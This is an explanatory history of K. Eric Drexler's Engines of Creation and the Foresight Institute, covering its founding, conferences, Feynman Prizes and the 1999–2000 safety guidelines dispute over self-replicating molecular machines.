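# Engines of Creation and the Founding of the Foresight Institute

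## The book and the founding of the institute, 1981 to 1987

The Foresight Institute is an American nonprofit organisation that promotes the safe and beneficial use of powerful new technologies. Its first subject was nanotechnology in the narrow sense of molecule-sized machinery that would build products atom by atom, also called molecular manufacturing. K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the institute in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, his popular book on the subject. No such machinery existed, but Drexler expected it to arrive abruptly and to be dangerous. He closed the book by urging readers to start work on the policies and institutions that society would need by then, and the institute was his and Peterson's attempt at that work.

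### From Feynman's talk to the assembler

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman gave a talk, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", which the California Institute of Technology printed the next year in its magazine *Engineering and Science*. Feynman proposed using systems of microscopic machines to build complex things, "maneuvering things atom by atom". In a history of its first thirty years, the Foresight Institute credits Drexler with a way to do this, which he described in a 1981 technical paper. Engineers would redesign proteins to hold reactive groups of atoms in exact positions. The first crude protein machines would help build better ones, leading after several generations to devices that could make almost any three-dimensional molecular structure to order.

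Proteins were the place to start because cells already use them as machinery. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is a programmable molecular machine. It joins amino acids in the order given by a strand of RNA, and the chain then folds into a working part. In the 1980s nobody could predict how a long natural chain would fold, and some biochemists despaired of designing proteins soon. Drexler replied that they were confusing a scientific problem with an engineering one, because an engineer needs only to find some chains that fold predictably, not to predict how natural proteins fold. He was right about this, and in a 1990 afterword he reported that William DeGrado and colleagues at Du Pont had designed a protein from scratch in 1988, though a protein that folds as planned is still a long way from a machine that places atoms.

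Drexler called the eventual machine an assembler. He pictured a box of about a million atoms with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape and moves the arm, conveyors bring up molecules, and the arm presses each one into place, where a chemical reaction bonds it. He estimated its speed at a million atoms per second, reasoning that fast enzymes process almost a million molecules per second and that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one can swing about fifty million times faster. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces the design at length under the name "Drexler Generic Assembler".

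Drexler later slightly narrowed his claim about how much such a machine could build. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2015), he noted that "universal assembler" had appeared in a section heading, but that he had not argued for universality in the strong sense. He also said that *Engines of Creation* used a less conservative standard of proof than *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book. The earlier book's figures are best read as estimates for a design that nobody had worked out in detail.

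### Replicators and gray goo

An assembler that can build a copy of itself is a replicator. Replication matters because a single molecular arm would take far too long to make anything large. Drexler estimated that a replicator would need several arms of a million atoms each, tape readers and chemical processors of similar complexity, and a simple computer of about 100 million atoms. The total was less than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to be safe. Working at a million atoms per second, a billion-atom machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about seventeen minutes, roughly as fast as bacteria replicate under good conditions.

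Suppose one such machine floats in a bottle of chemicals. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying. The original alone would make 36 copies, but each copy also builds more, so the population doubles every round and reaches 2³⁶, or 68.7 billion, which matches the "over 68 billion" in the book.

That population would be almost invisible. If the atoms are mostly carbon, each replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms and the whole population a little over a milligram. If the doubling continued, the replicators would weigh a ton after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours, and as much as the Earth after about 138, or 38 hours. Both results agree with Drexler's "less than a day" and "less than two days". His estimate of another four hours for the replicators to outweigh the Sun and planets together is slightly too low. The Sun has about 333,000 times the mass of the Earth, so this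 would take just over eighteen more doublings, or about five hours.

Drexler added that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before this, so the calculation shows how fast replicators could multiply but doesn't predict how many there would be. In the gray goo scenario, the replicators feed on the living world instead. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle find fears of self-replicating machines in writers as early as the 1910s, and they credit Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale replicators. By 1990 Drexler thought he had described the danger misleadingly. In that year's afterword, he wrote that a replicator designed for a vat of special fluid could no more run wild by accident than a car could learn to refuel from tree sap, and that the real problem was deliberate abuse. The institute later moved away from free-moving assemblers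 altogether, but the image of gray goo persisted.

### Machines that design machines

Drexler wrote in the book that artificial intelligence would make all this happen faster. He separated "technical AI", which deals with the physical world and leads to automated engineering, from "social AI", which deals with people and leads to machines that can pass for human in conversation. He expected technical AI to matter more and perhaps to come sooner.

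Drexler's main example was EURISKO, a program by Stanford's Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb by varying them and keeping the ones that worked. Lenat had it design fleets for a naval war game and test them overnight in simulated battles, and he culled the results in the morning. The fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit and the program 40. Drexler extrapolated from EURISKO to programs that would invent molecular machines, at first with an engineer and eventually without one. Since electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, he thought brainlike hardware could run a million times faster than a brain, and a year of its work might equal a million years of human engineering.

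The war game is weak evidence for such broad claims. Its simulator could apply the official rules exactly, but a program that designs molecular machines has to rely on a simulation that may get the chemistry wrong. Drexler admitted that genuine AI would require new science, which put it "beyond firm projection". He was fairly hopeful that people could trust such systems, and he wanted many AI systems of different designs to check one another, much as courts and legislatures do.

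### Why prepare so early

Drexler saw reason to act in 1986, even if the first assembler was decades away, because competition would keep the research going. Each small advance in biochemistry or computing would bring medical, military or commercial gains, so companies and states would keep pursuing them. If one country banned the research, he argued, it would continue in another, quite possibly a more repressive one. Meanwhile, engineers could design products on computers before any assembler existed to build them. Drexler called this design-ahead, and it meant that years of work could turn into hardware almost at once when the first assembler ran. He expected the public to notice only as the breakthrough drew near, and then to seize on whatever policy ideas were in circulation, sound or not. The useful thing to do in the meantime was to debate the ideas and spread the good ones.

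Drexler proposed several safeguards. One was the sealed assembler laboratory, a device the size of a thumb with a working space no wider than a human hair. The user would steer the assembler arms from a computer screen. Sensors, a diamond shell and a small charge would surround the working space, and the charge would burn the contents if anyone tried to break in. This design would let information out but keep replicators in. Outside the laboratories, people would use limited assemblers, which make only what their designers have programmed and copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. A public safety review would decide which designs to release for general use.

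Neither measure helps against someone who builds a hostile replicator independently. For that threat, Drexler proposed active shields, defensive nanomachines that would patrol for dangerous replicators as white blood cells do for germs. He acknowledged that a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a shield, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system, and that nobody can build shields until assemblers exist. There would therefore be a period of danger. His plan for surviving it was for the democracies to build assemblers first, with enough of a lead to proceed carefully. This plan relies, among other things, on whoever is in the lead behaving well.

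Two further proposals concerned how a society finds out what is true. Drexler took the first, the fact forum, from the scientist Arthur Kantrowitz. Advocates on each side of a technical dispute question each other in public before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields, which reports what is known and what is uncertain but makes no recommendations. Kantrowitz had tried this at Berkeley with a geneticist and a biochemist who disagreed about the health hazards of the Love Canal chemical dump, and they and the panel agreed on eleven statements of fact. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one dispute between two willing participants. Drexler noted that Ford, Carter and Reagan had all endorsed a government version as candidates but had not acted on it as president.

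The other proposal, hypertext publishing, was for an electronic library with links that run both ways, so that anyone reading a claim could also find its refutations. In 1996 Drexler called the World Wide Web a major step towards this, but said it still lacked some of the necessary abilities.

### Can nobody stop it?

Most of this rests on the claim that the technology cannot be stopped, which is the weakest part of the argument. Drexler argued that personal restraint and local laws would leave others free to carry on. A worldwide treaty would fail, he thought, because no natural line separates ordinary biochemistry from nanotechnology, or ordinary computing from AI, and because inspectors could never rule out a hidden laboratory close to success. Stopping the technology by force would require one power to conquer and occupy its nuclear-armed rivals and then watch the whole world forever.

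Drexler's point about hidden laboratories is hard to reconcile with his warning, a few pages later, against a secret crash programme by the democracies. He argued that such a programme would involve too many people for too many years to stay hidden from the Soviet leadership. If so, the democracies could presumably discover a Soviet programme too, and a treaty would be easier to police than he allowed, at least until the first breakthrough. His objection is much stronger after that point, when replicators would be too small to see and the methods widely known.

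Slowing a technology is also different from stopping it. Drexler saw some value in delay, and wrote that "selective, intelligently targeted delay" would have a role. If the goal is to prepare, a ten-year delay would be very useful, and a ban that some people evaded might still provide time. His 1990 afterword suggested starting serious development early, while the tools are poor, so that progress would be slower and the public debate longer. That proposal assumes people can influence the pace of development.

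The steady improvement of computer chips since the 1950s is weaker evidence that progress is unstoppable than it looks. *Slowing Moore's Law* points out that nobody seriously tried to slow it in all that time. There may also be effective uses of force short of conquest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Drexler had foreseen something like this. He feared that the Soviet Union might attack a Western crash programme while it still could, but he saw this as a danger rather than a way to slow research. Such sabotage might restrain a race between a few large projects, but it would not end research everywhere, which Drexler said force could not do.

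The book makes a good case that a complete and permanent halt is unlikely, but its argument that people cannot control the timing is weak. No government banned assemblers, yet forty years later nobody has built one, so competition also proved a weaker force than Drexler supposed. Even if people can control the timing, the case for preparing holds, because the technology might come and good institutions take a long time to build.

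### The founding

Drexler came to nanotechnology from the campaign to settle space, a story the historian Patrick McCray tells in *The Visioneers* (2013), which Distillations' *A Future without Limits* reviews. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Drexler helped the physicist Gerard O'Neill build a prototype mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult for launching material off the Moon. He also served on the board of the L5 Society, a grassroots group that wanted to build O'Neill's space colonies. Work on solar sails made of extremely thin metal film turned his attention to new ways of manufacturing. By the early 1980s, quarrels over the commercial and military use of space had split the colonisation movement. Its supporters often found common ground with people drawn to nanotechnology, which gave a new organisation likely recruits.

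In McCray's account, both men struggled to popularise their theories while keeping authority over the people who took them up. Drexler had worried about a similar problem in the book. He wrote that ideas split up as they spread, and that someone who heard about the danger of nanotechnology without the proposed defences would despair. A permanent organisation was one way to keep presenting the two together.

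Sources differ on who gets the title of founder. The EA Forum's *Foresight Institute* page names Drexler and Peterson. A caption in the Foresight Institute's *1989*, a page about its first conference, describes Peterson as a "co-founder" and James C. Bennett as a "founding board member". The masthead of the institute's newsletter of 15 October 1988 (Foresight Institute, 1988) lists these three as the whole board of directors, with Drexler as president and Peterson as secretary-treasurer.

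The same masthead suggests a small operation. Peterson edited the newsletter, Russell Mills put it together with the title of "Assembler", and the editors asked readers to send in clippings. Two of the four advisers had helped to shape the book, Kantrowitz through the fact forum and the MIT AI researcher Marvin Minsky by writing the foreword. The other two were Stewart Brand and Gerald Feinberg.

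Minsky wrote in his foreword that Drexler had tried out his ideas for years on sceptics and enthusiasts around MIT, and the institute held one of its earliest symposiums there in January 1987. Its first conference was in Palo Alto, California, in October 1989. By 1990 its address was a post office box in Palo Alto, and Drexler had taught a course on nanotechnology at nearby Stanford, by his account the first at any university.

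The Foresight Institute itself, writing some thirty years afterwards, is the source for the MIT symposium and for the statement that the institute began as a vehicle for the book's ideas. Peterson's memories also reached historians late. *My Visit to the Foresight Institute* (2006) describes the start of a formal oral history interview with her that November and a search through some thirty boxes in storage. Most held books or financial papers, but the visitor singled out conference material from 1989 onwards and hard-to-find articles and lectures by Peterson, Drexler and others.

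Early readers noticed the book's warnings as well as its promise. Compute! (1987), a magazine for home computer users, reported in October 1987 that Drexler had devoted the second half of the book to ways of containing the technology, and found his case compelling. According to the Foresight Institute, by November 1987 it was already defending its own meaning of "nanotechnology", after a British trade journal reported on public funding for "nanotechnology" and defined it as making and measuring things with dimensions or tolerances between 0.1 and 100 nanometres. That definition included work that did not involve deliberately placing individual atoms.

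## Conferences and the Feynman Prizes, 1989 to 2026

In the late 1980s, the people who might have judged Drexler's proposals worked in separate fields and had little reason to meet. Foresight's first large project was a conference to bring them together. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, announced it to an online discussion group in July 1989. Merkle (1989) explained in *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology* that it would take about 150 people, by invitation. Anyone else who wanted to come had to persuade a selection committee.

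### The first conference

Stanford University was to host the conference on 27 to 29 October 1989, but the Loma Prieta earthquake struck the San Francisco Bay Area ten days before it opened. The organisers moved sessions to the Garden Court Hotel in Palo Alto, where they had already planned to hold the opening reception. The Foresight Institute now writes that all the sessions moved. According to the archived programme in its *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, "most" of them moved, and Saturday evening's talks were at the Stanford Faculty Club.

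Foresight calls this the first comprehensive conference on nanotechnology, though it was not the first conference on the subject. Cramer (1989), in *Report on Nanocon 1*, described one that a local study group had helped to sponsor in Seattle that February. The Palo Alto meeting was unusual for the range of working scientists it attracted. Protein designers, chemists and microscope specialists shared the programme with people who built quantum transistors and tiny mechanical sensors. They came from three continents, and Hiroyuki Sasabe of the Japanese research institute RIKEN reported on molecular engineering in Japan. Drexler cited the Japanese effort in warning that the United States would fall behind, much as he had cited foreign competition in *Engines of Creation*.

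Two of the talks described laboratory work that an assembler would need. Tracy Handel of Du Pont presented a protein designed from scratch, which supported the protein route that Drexler had proposed in 1981. John Foster of IBM's Almaden laboratory showed images of atoms and described pinning single molecules to a surface. A few weeks later Don Eigler, at the same laboratory, spelled out "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. Neither technique could yet build anything by chemical reaction, but both let researchers control structures at the scale an assembler would require.

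Drexler outlined an assembler that would position molecules with a standard deviation of less than 0.04 nanometres, about a quarter of the length of a carbon–carbon bond in diamond. Neighbouring hydrogen atoms on one common diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart. If the errors followed a bell curve, an arm that only just met Drexler's figure would stray more than halfway towards a given neighbour about once in 1,200 attempts. That error rate is low enough for placing one molecule but too high for building a product with millions of parts, so a practical machine would need to be steadier or check each placement.

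Most of Sunday afternoon was about the consequences of nanotechnology. Merkle spoke about risk and how to control self-replicating systems. The political scientist Lester Milbrath asked whether society would be wise enough to use the technology well, the economist Gordon Tullock discussed its economic effects, and Arthur Kantrowitz, the proponent of fact forums, argued for open rather than secret research. A closing panel discussed which public policy mistakes to avoid.

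Foresight says that the organisers built these subjects into the programme from the start, and Merkle's July timetable confirms it. It lists twenty minutes for risk assessment and half an hour each for economics, politics and the panel. That was a modest amount of time for an institute founded to prepare society for a dangerous technology, but it was probably sensible, since a weekend devoted to the dangers of gray goo would have attracted fewer chemists.

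Most of the evidence that the meeting succeeded comes from people who attended. One told Foresight that it had legitimised the field. Peter Schwartz called it "likely to be a seminal event", but his firm, the Global Business Network, was a co-sponsor. MIT Press published the proceedings in 1992, and a review in the *Biophysical Journal* praised the mix of researchers and called the book an accessible introduction. The publication and review are better evidence that the meeting was respectable, but not that assemblers were feasible. The dispute over the subject's name continued. Garfinkel (1990), in a critique for *Whole Earth Review*, noted that the head of a national laboratory at Cornell used "nanotechnology" to mean making ever smaller devices with chip-industry methods.

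### The later meetings and their critics

The second conference, in November 1991, was again by invitation. According to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Conference* (1991), the sponsors included Stanford's materials science department and a research centre at the University of Tokyo. A third meeting, in November 1992, was for entrepreneurs, policymakers, students and investors. The Foresight Institute counts seventeen further technical conferences between 1993 and 2014. Many began with a day of tutorials so that, for example, chemists could follow the physics. The early ones led to special issues of the journal *Nanotechnology*, but Foresight later made the talks confidential to encourage people to present unpublished results. This may have made speakers more candid, but it left outsiders with less evidence for judging the later meetings.

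Foresight also held private gatherings for its Senior Associates, who promised to support it for five years. Vetter (1994), in *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering*, reported that more than 70 of them attended a day of talks by Drexler, Merkle and others. Plans for the 1995 gathering included putting Foresight's material on the World Wide Web and adding the two-way links that Drexler had wanted for hypertext publishing.

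A sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, was founded in 1991 to support research directly, while Foresight concentrated on education and policy. The two overlapped in practice, and the Foresight Institute's *Eighth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology* lists them as joint sponsors of the 2000 meeting in Bethesda, Maryland.

The best-known attack on the meetings was "Waiting for Breakthroughs", an article about Drexler and his followers that the journalist Gary Stix published in *Scientific American* in April 1996. Stix compared their work to what Feynman had called cargo cult science, which has the outward forms of research but not the substance. Foresight replied on its website that Stix had found no technical error in *Nanosystems*. The reply was fair, but it did not answer the complaint in Stix's title about the wait, because a design can be free of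 known errors and still be decades away from any test.

Some working scientists shared the doubt. The Harvard chemist George Whitesides, a pioneer of molecular self-assembly, told MIT Technology Review that if anything there was less enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas than at the beginning, because people now knew more about making things at this scale. He credited Drexler with imagining what such a world might be like. The magazine also reported a criticism that Drexler had refused to revise the original picture of tiny robots as the science advanced. Foresight was still open to such critics, and its page for the 1999 conference lists Whitesides alongside Merkle.

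By the late 1990s the conferences had drifted somewhat from assemblers. Hutton (1999) reported in *6th Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology* that the main theme of the 1998 meeting was biological motors, such as the one that drives the tail of the bacterium *E. coli*. The Foresight Institute's *Presentation Abstracts* for 1999 lists more than 90 talks and posters, and only one has the word "assemblers" in its title. Six of the 22 invited talks were about nanotubes, which are hollow cylinders a few nanometres wide, usually of carbon. Other contributors discussed pesticide delivery and insulation for the space shuttle. Titles are a crude guide, and work on nanotubes or self-assembly might well be useful to molecular manufacturing. Still, Christine Peterson seems to have noticed the drift. In the Foresight Institute's *Experts to explore advanced nanotechnology at new conference*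 (2004), she called that year's meeting "the first conference to focus on molecular machine systems and advanced nanotechnology", although Foresight had been holding conferences for fifteen years.

### How the Feynman Prizes work

The prizes grew out of the 1992 meeting. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes*, they go to researchers whose recent work has done most to advance molecular manufacturing, which the institute describes as Feynman's goal. Foresight gave one prize in 1993 and another in 1995. Since 1997 it has given two a year, one for theory and one for experiment, each now worth $5,000. Foresight staff and outside organisations suggest candidates. A panel made up mostly of former winners and other academics, which changes every year, makes most of the selection decisions. There is also a $1,000 award for students.

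The deadline for the 2026 prizes was 31 July, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology*. Foresight appears not to have announced the winners by 5 December. That would not be unusually late, since the Foresight Institute (2020) announced the 2020 winners on 4 December.

### Two winning results

Charles Musgrave, then a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), won the first prize for modelling a tool that would remove a single hydrogen atom. Hydrogen atoms normally cap the carbon atoms at the surface of a diamond and leave it inert. To add material, a machine must first pull off one chosen hydrogen atom, without disturbing its neighbours, so that the next piece can bond there.

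The proposed tool ends in two carbon atoms joined by a triple bond. A handle holds the inner atom. The outer one has an unpaired electron and binds hydrogen about a third more strongly than the diamond does, so a hydrogen atom is more stable on the tip than on the diamond surface. How readily it moves from one to the other depends on the energy barrier between them. In a 1991 paper, Musgrave, Merkle and two colleagues calculated that barrier from quantum mechanics. They used isobutane, a four-carbon molecule, as a model of the diamond because its central carbon atom has much the same surroundings as one at the diamond surface. The calculated barrier was zero, which meant that the reaction should work at room temperature.

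The result covered only one step. It left open how to aim the tip, how to remove the captured hydrogen so the tool could be reused, and how to add carbon afterwards. But it turned part of Drexler's sketch into a chemical claim that others could check.

Nadrian Seeman of New York University won the 1995 Feynman Prize for building objects from DNA. DNA normally forms a long, unbranched double helix, which is unsuitable for making a box. Branched DNA occurs in cells when two molecules exchange segments, but the branch point can slide because the sequences on either side of it match. Seeman chose sequences without that symmetry, so the strands paired fully in only one arrangement and the branch stayed in place.

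A branch with three arms can serve as the corner of a cube. Each arm ends in a short single strand, called a sticky end, that pairs only with a matching strand, so the choice of sequences determines which corners join. An enzyme then seals the joints. In the cube that Seeman and Junghuei Chen published in 1991, each edge was a double helix of 20 base pairs, about 7 nanometres long. A closed loop of DNA ran around each face and linked with the loops of the neighbouring faces. Chen and Seeman cut the cube with enzymes and examined the fragments. This showed that the strands were linked as planned, but it did not show that the corners were square. Seeman's group later made a truncated octahedron, which has 24 corners.

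The DNA strands drifted in solution until they met complementary strands, and the designer controlled the assembly only through their sequences. This approach is closer to the protein route of 1981 than to a robotic arm in a vacuum, and it progressed much faster. The Foresight Institute credits Seeman's work with founding structural DNA nanotechnology, and researchers in that field won several later Feynman Prizes.

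### The Grand Prize

Foresight also offers $250,000 to the first team to build both a robotic arm and a computing device that meet its specifications. Two entrepreneurs, James Von Ehr and Marc Arnold, gave the money in the mid-1990s. The arm must fit inside a cube 100 nanometres on a side. It must move on command to any sequence of positions within a 50-nanometre cube, with an accuracy of 0.1 nanometres, and keep up 1,000 moves a second for a minute. The computing device must fit inside a cube 50 nanometres on a side and add any two eight-bit binary numbers (0 to 255).

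The size limit on the arm is generous by the standards of *Engines of Creation*. A solid diamond cube of that size holds about 176 million atoms, while Drexler's assembler had about a million. The limit on the adder is stricter. One face of its cube covers 2,500 square nanometres. The densest commercial chips hold roughly 300 million transistors per square millimetre, so each transistor takes up about 3,300 square nanometres, more than the whole face, and an ordinary eight-bit adder needs a couple of hundred transistors. The chip industry is therefore unlikely to win the prize by continuing on its present course.

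The Foresight Institute lists the Grand Prize as "yet to be claimed". The prize money is small compared with the cost of such a project, and Drexler said that the other rewards of a breakthrough would be far greater. The prize has mainly served to define success precisely enough that Foresight cannot easily claim it early.

### Do the prizes predict Nobels?

Foresight advertises the annual prizes as a guide to future Nobel laureates. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman Prizes Winners 2024* says the prizes "have a knack for spotting" future laureates, and the Foresight Institute (2025) refers to a strong record of anticipating them. Both cite Fraser Stoddart, who won a Feynman Prize in 2007 and a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2016, and David Baker, who won a Feynman Prize in 2004 and a share of the chemistry Nobel in 2024.

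By the end of 2025, Foresight had given 60 theory and experiment prizes to 83 different people. Ben Feringa received the 2025 experiment prize after sharing the 2016 Nobel with Stoddart, so he cannot count as a prediction. Of the other 82 people, two later won a Nobel, or about 2.4 per cent. Recent winners have had little time to win one, so it is fairer to look at the 42 people who won by 2007. Both laureates are in that group, which makes the rate just under 5 per cent.

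None of the six winners of the 2026 Nobel Prizes in the sciences has won a Feynman Prize. Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai won the chemistry prize (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026*, 2026), and Francis Halzen won the physics prize (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026*, 2026). Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel won the medicine prize (Freeman, *Inventors of optogenetics win Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, 2026).

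Two future Nobel laureates out of 82 is still far more than picking working scientists at random would produce. But a panel that picks famous chemists will catch some future laureates without any special foresight, and Stoddart was famous by 2007. Baker is a better example of foresight. He and Brian Kuhlman won the Feynman Prize for RosettaDesign, software for designing proteins, soon after their group had used computational design to make a protein with a shape unknown in nature. Baker received a Nobel for that line of work twenty years later, in 2024.

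The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was for molecular machines, the closest the Nobel committee has come to Foresight's subject. Of the three winners, Foresight had recognised Stoddart beforehand, honoured Feringa afterwards and never chose Jean-Pierre Sauvage. Two good early choices in more than thirty years is respectable, but calling them a "track record" overstates them.

### What the prizes rewarded

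The prizes' own criterion, progress towards building products with molecular machines, is a harder test. By a rough count, six of the 60 prizes went to people designing or simulating such machines. The first was Musgrave's, and the others went to a NASA team in 1997, Merkle and Stephen Walch in 1998, William Goddard's Caltech group in 1999, Don Brenner in 2002 and Robert Freitas in 2009. All six were for calculations, and all but Musgrave's were theory prizes.

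The experimental prizes mostly honoured related skills, such as moving single atoms with microscope tips, folding DNA into shapes or making molecules that turn. Joseph Lyding won in 2014 for work close to Musgrave's idea. He removed chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon, but used the current from a microscope tip instead of a reactive molecule. Other winners' work was less closely related. James Collins won in 2023 for synthetic gene circuits, and Klaus-Robert Müller in 2024 for applying machine learning to science.

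A broader definition of work towards molecular manufacturing could include more of the winners. David Leigh won in 2007 for designing and making molecular machines, and his group later built one that moves along a molecular track and joins amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does, but very slowly. Classifying his work by subject in 2007 would have missed that potential. But the prizewinning work still looks more like a survey of good nanoscale science than a programme leading to a factory. Foresight had little choice with the experimental prize, because there were so few experiments on molecular manufacturing.

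The circle of theorists was also small, as few people worked on the subject. Merkle and Goddard co-wrote Musgrave's paper, and both later won Feynman Prizes. *MIT Technology Review* described Merkle as a director of Foresight, and Freitas worked at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing. Without showing favouritism, these ties make the prizes closest to Foresight's aims weak evidence that outside scientists had accepted those aims.

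In a 2010 article in *Social Science Information*, the sociologists of science Anne Marcovich and Terry Shinn used the Feynman Prize laureates of 1993 to 2007 as a sample to examine social and intellectual patterns in their research. They considered the prize prestigious and its winners reasonably representative of notable work in the parts of nanotechnology it covers. The list of winners fits that assessment well. In a 2014 book, they argued that by starting so early the prizes had made nanotechnology better known and influenced its direction. That influence is harder to establish, because a study of winners cannot show what they would have done without a prize, and $5,000 pays for little laboratory research.

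## Safety guidelines and the dispute over self-replicating machines, 1999 to 2009

In February 1999, Foresight and its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, sponsored a weekend workshop in Monterey, California. Twelve people there drafted safety guidelines for those working on molecular manufacturing, although the machines the guidelines covered had not yet been built.

### The Monterey workshop

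The workshop ran from 19 to 21 February. Participants included Drexler, Peterson, Merkle, James Bennett and Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee. Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing also took part and later did most of the rewriting.

The guidelines were modeled on rules that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in the 1970s for recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. The Foresight Institute notes that privately funded researchers voluntarily submitted their experiments for review, and that the NIH relaxed the rules over time. But the NIH paid for much of American biology and could withhold grants from a university that broke the rules. Gene splicing also already existed, so reviewers could judge real experiments. Foresight had no comparable funds and no experiments to review.

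The group discussed drafts at Foresight meetings during 1999, and Merkle attached one to his testimony to Congress that June. Its members were still debating whether the text was ready when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Joy warned that self-replicating machines might destroy the living world, and proposed giving up the research. Foresight invited him to discuss the draft in May and published it on 14 June. Readers could attach comments to the web page with software called Crit, a small version of the hypertext publishing that Drexler had wanted.

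Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect laboratories and charge careless ones more. The published Guidelines proposed only insurance discounts for developers who certify that they comply. Neither proposal would do much about the worst accidents, because no insurer could pay for a ruined biosphere and so no premium would reflect that risk.

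### How the safeguards work

The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Most of the other design rules are ways of achieving this.

Suppose a company keeps replicators in a tank, where they multiply and then make a drug. They run on a fuel that does not occur in nature, which the Guidelines call an artificial "vitamin". A transmitter outside the tank broadcasts each instruction to the machines, which carry no blueprint. If a pipe bursts and some reach a river, they stop because they have neither fuel nor instructions.

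Freitas and Merkle describe a design that combines the two safeguards. Tiny robotic arms on two surfaces build more arms, doubling their number each round until they cover the surfaces. The arms depend on outside power and control signals, and they cannot make their own parts, which come from a chip-making process. In 2015 research groups at Harvard and Yale tested the vitamin idea in living cells by engineering *E. coli* to depend on an artificial amino acid. In their safest strains, they detected no cells that could survive without it.

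Another problem is that a replicator carrying its own blueprint could evolve through copying errors. One wrong bit in a plain blueprint might make an arm slightly longer, and a few such changes might help the machine survive outside the tank. The Guidelines therefore call for an encrypted blueprint, so that any copying error would turn the decoded blueprint into nonsense and the copy would fail. Designers would need a cipher that spreads any change through the whole blueprint. In a simple stream cipher, one wrong bit in the stored text produces only one wrong bit in the decoded text, so the mutation would survive.

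Termination dates limit the damage if the other barriers fail. A machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and escapes with an hour left can complete three rounds of copying, producing a total of eight machines before they all stop. Every copy must keep the original machine's termination date, because if each started with a fresh hour, the copying would never end. Audit trails, which record what the machines have copied, help investigators trace a leak to its source, but only after it has happened.

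These measures work well against spills, mutations and carelessness. They work less well against theft, since someone who seizes the transmitter can send other instructions, and someone who learns to make the fuel can keep stolen machines running. They do nothing to stop a designer who omits them because he wants a replicator to spread. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, conceded that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. He thought terrorists would have considerable difficulty building such a replicator, and proposed monitoring and an "immune system" to defend against it, much like Drexler's active shields.

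### Joy and the argument over bans

Foresight's main argument against a ban was that evasion would defeat it. A fully effective ban might remove the risk, but one that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. The workshop group therefore endorsed no treaty, though it acknowledged reasonable arguments on both sides. In the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Merkle repeated Drexler's argument that democracies should develop the technology first.

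Joy had been an early reader of *Engines of Creation* and had raised the ethical questions at a nanotechnology conference in 1989. Physicists then persuaded him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon. Joy (2000) explained that he changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a physicist told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical. He now thought assemblers were quite likely within twenty years. He argued that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, but a self-replicating weapon might need little more than knowledge. He rejected Drexler's proposed shields because a defence powerful enough to stop replicators might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

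The 0.01 per cent argument is weaker than it sounds. If a technology needs 100,000 researchers for twenty years, ten evaders, or 0.01 per cent of them, would need 200,000 years at the same rate. Real evaders would need much less time because they could use advances in ordinary chemistry and computing, but the ban would still slow them until those advances had made the last step small. The argument also counts against the Guidelines, since anyone willing to defy a treaty would ignore a voluntary code. A code does let responsible developers keep their lead and prepare defences, so the choice between a ban and a code depends heavily on whether those defences can work, which nobody could test.

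Joy's precedent also has problems. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention extended the ban to other countries. Jacobstein replied that the treaty "was being violated on a massive scale even before the ink was dry". Joy proposed a similar verification regime, but the treaty has never had an inspectorate and so offered little to copy. Molecular manufacturing would also have a great many civilian uses, whereas biological weapons have few. Joy accepted that inspectors would need to look inside commercial laboratories, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets.

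Even so, few states have built biological weapons, and Foresight's text suggested that moral repugnance may have held them back. An imperfect ban can evidently be better than none. But in 2000 a ban on the whole field would have restricted useful chemistry because of a machine nobody knew how to build. Joy's twenty years have passed without an assembler, so waiting turned out to be safe, though he could not have known it would be.

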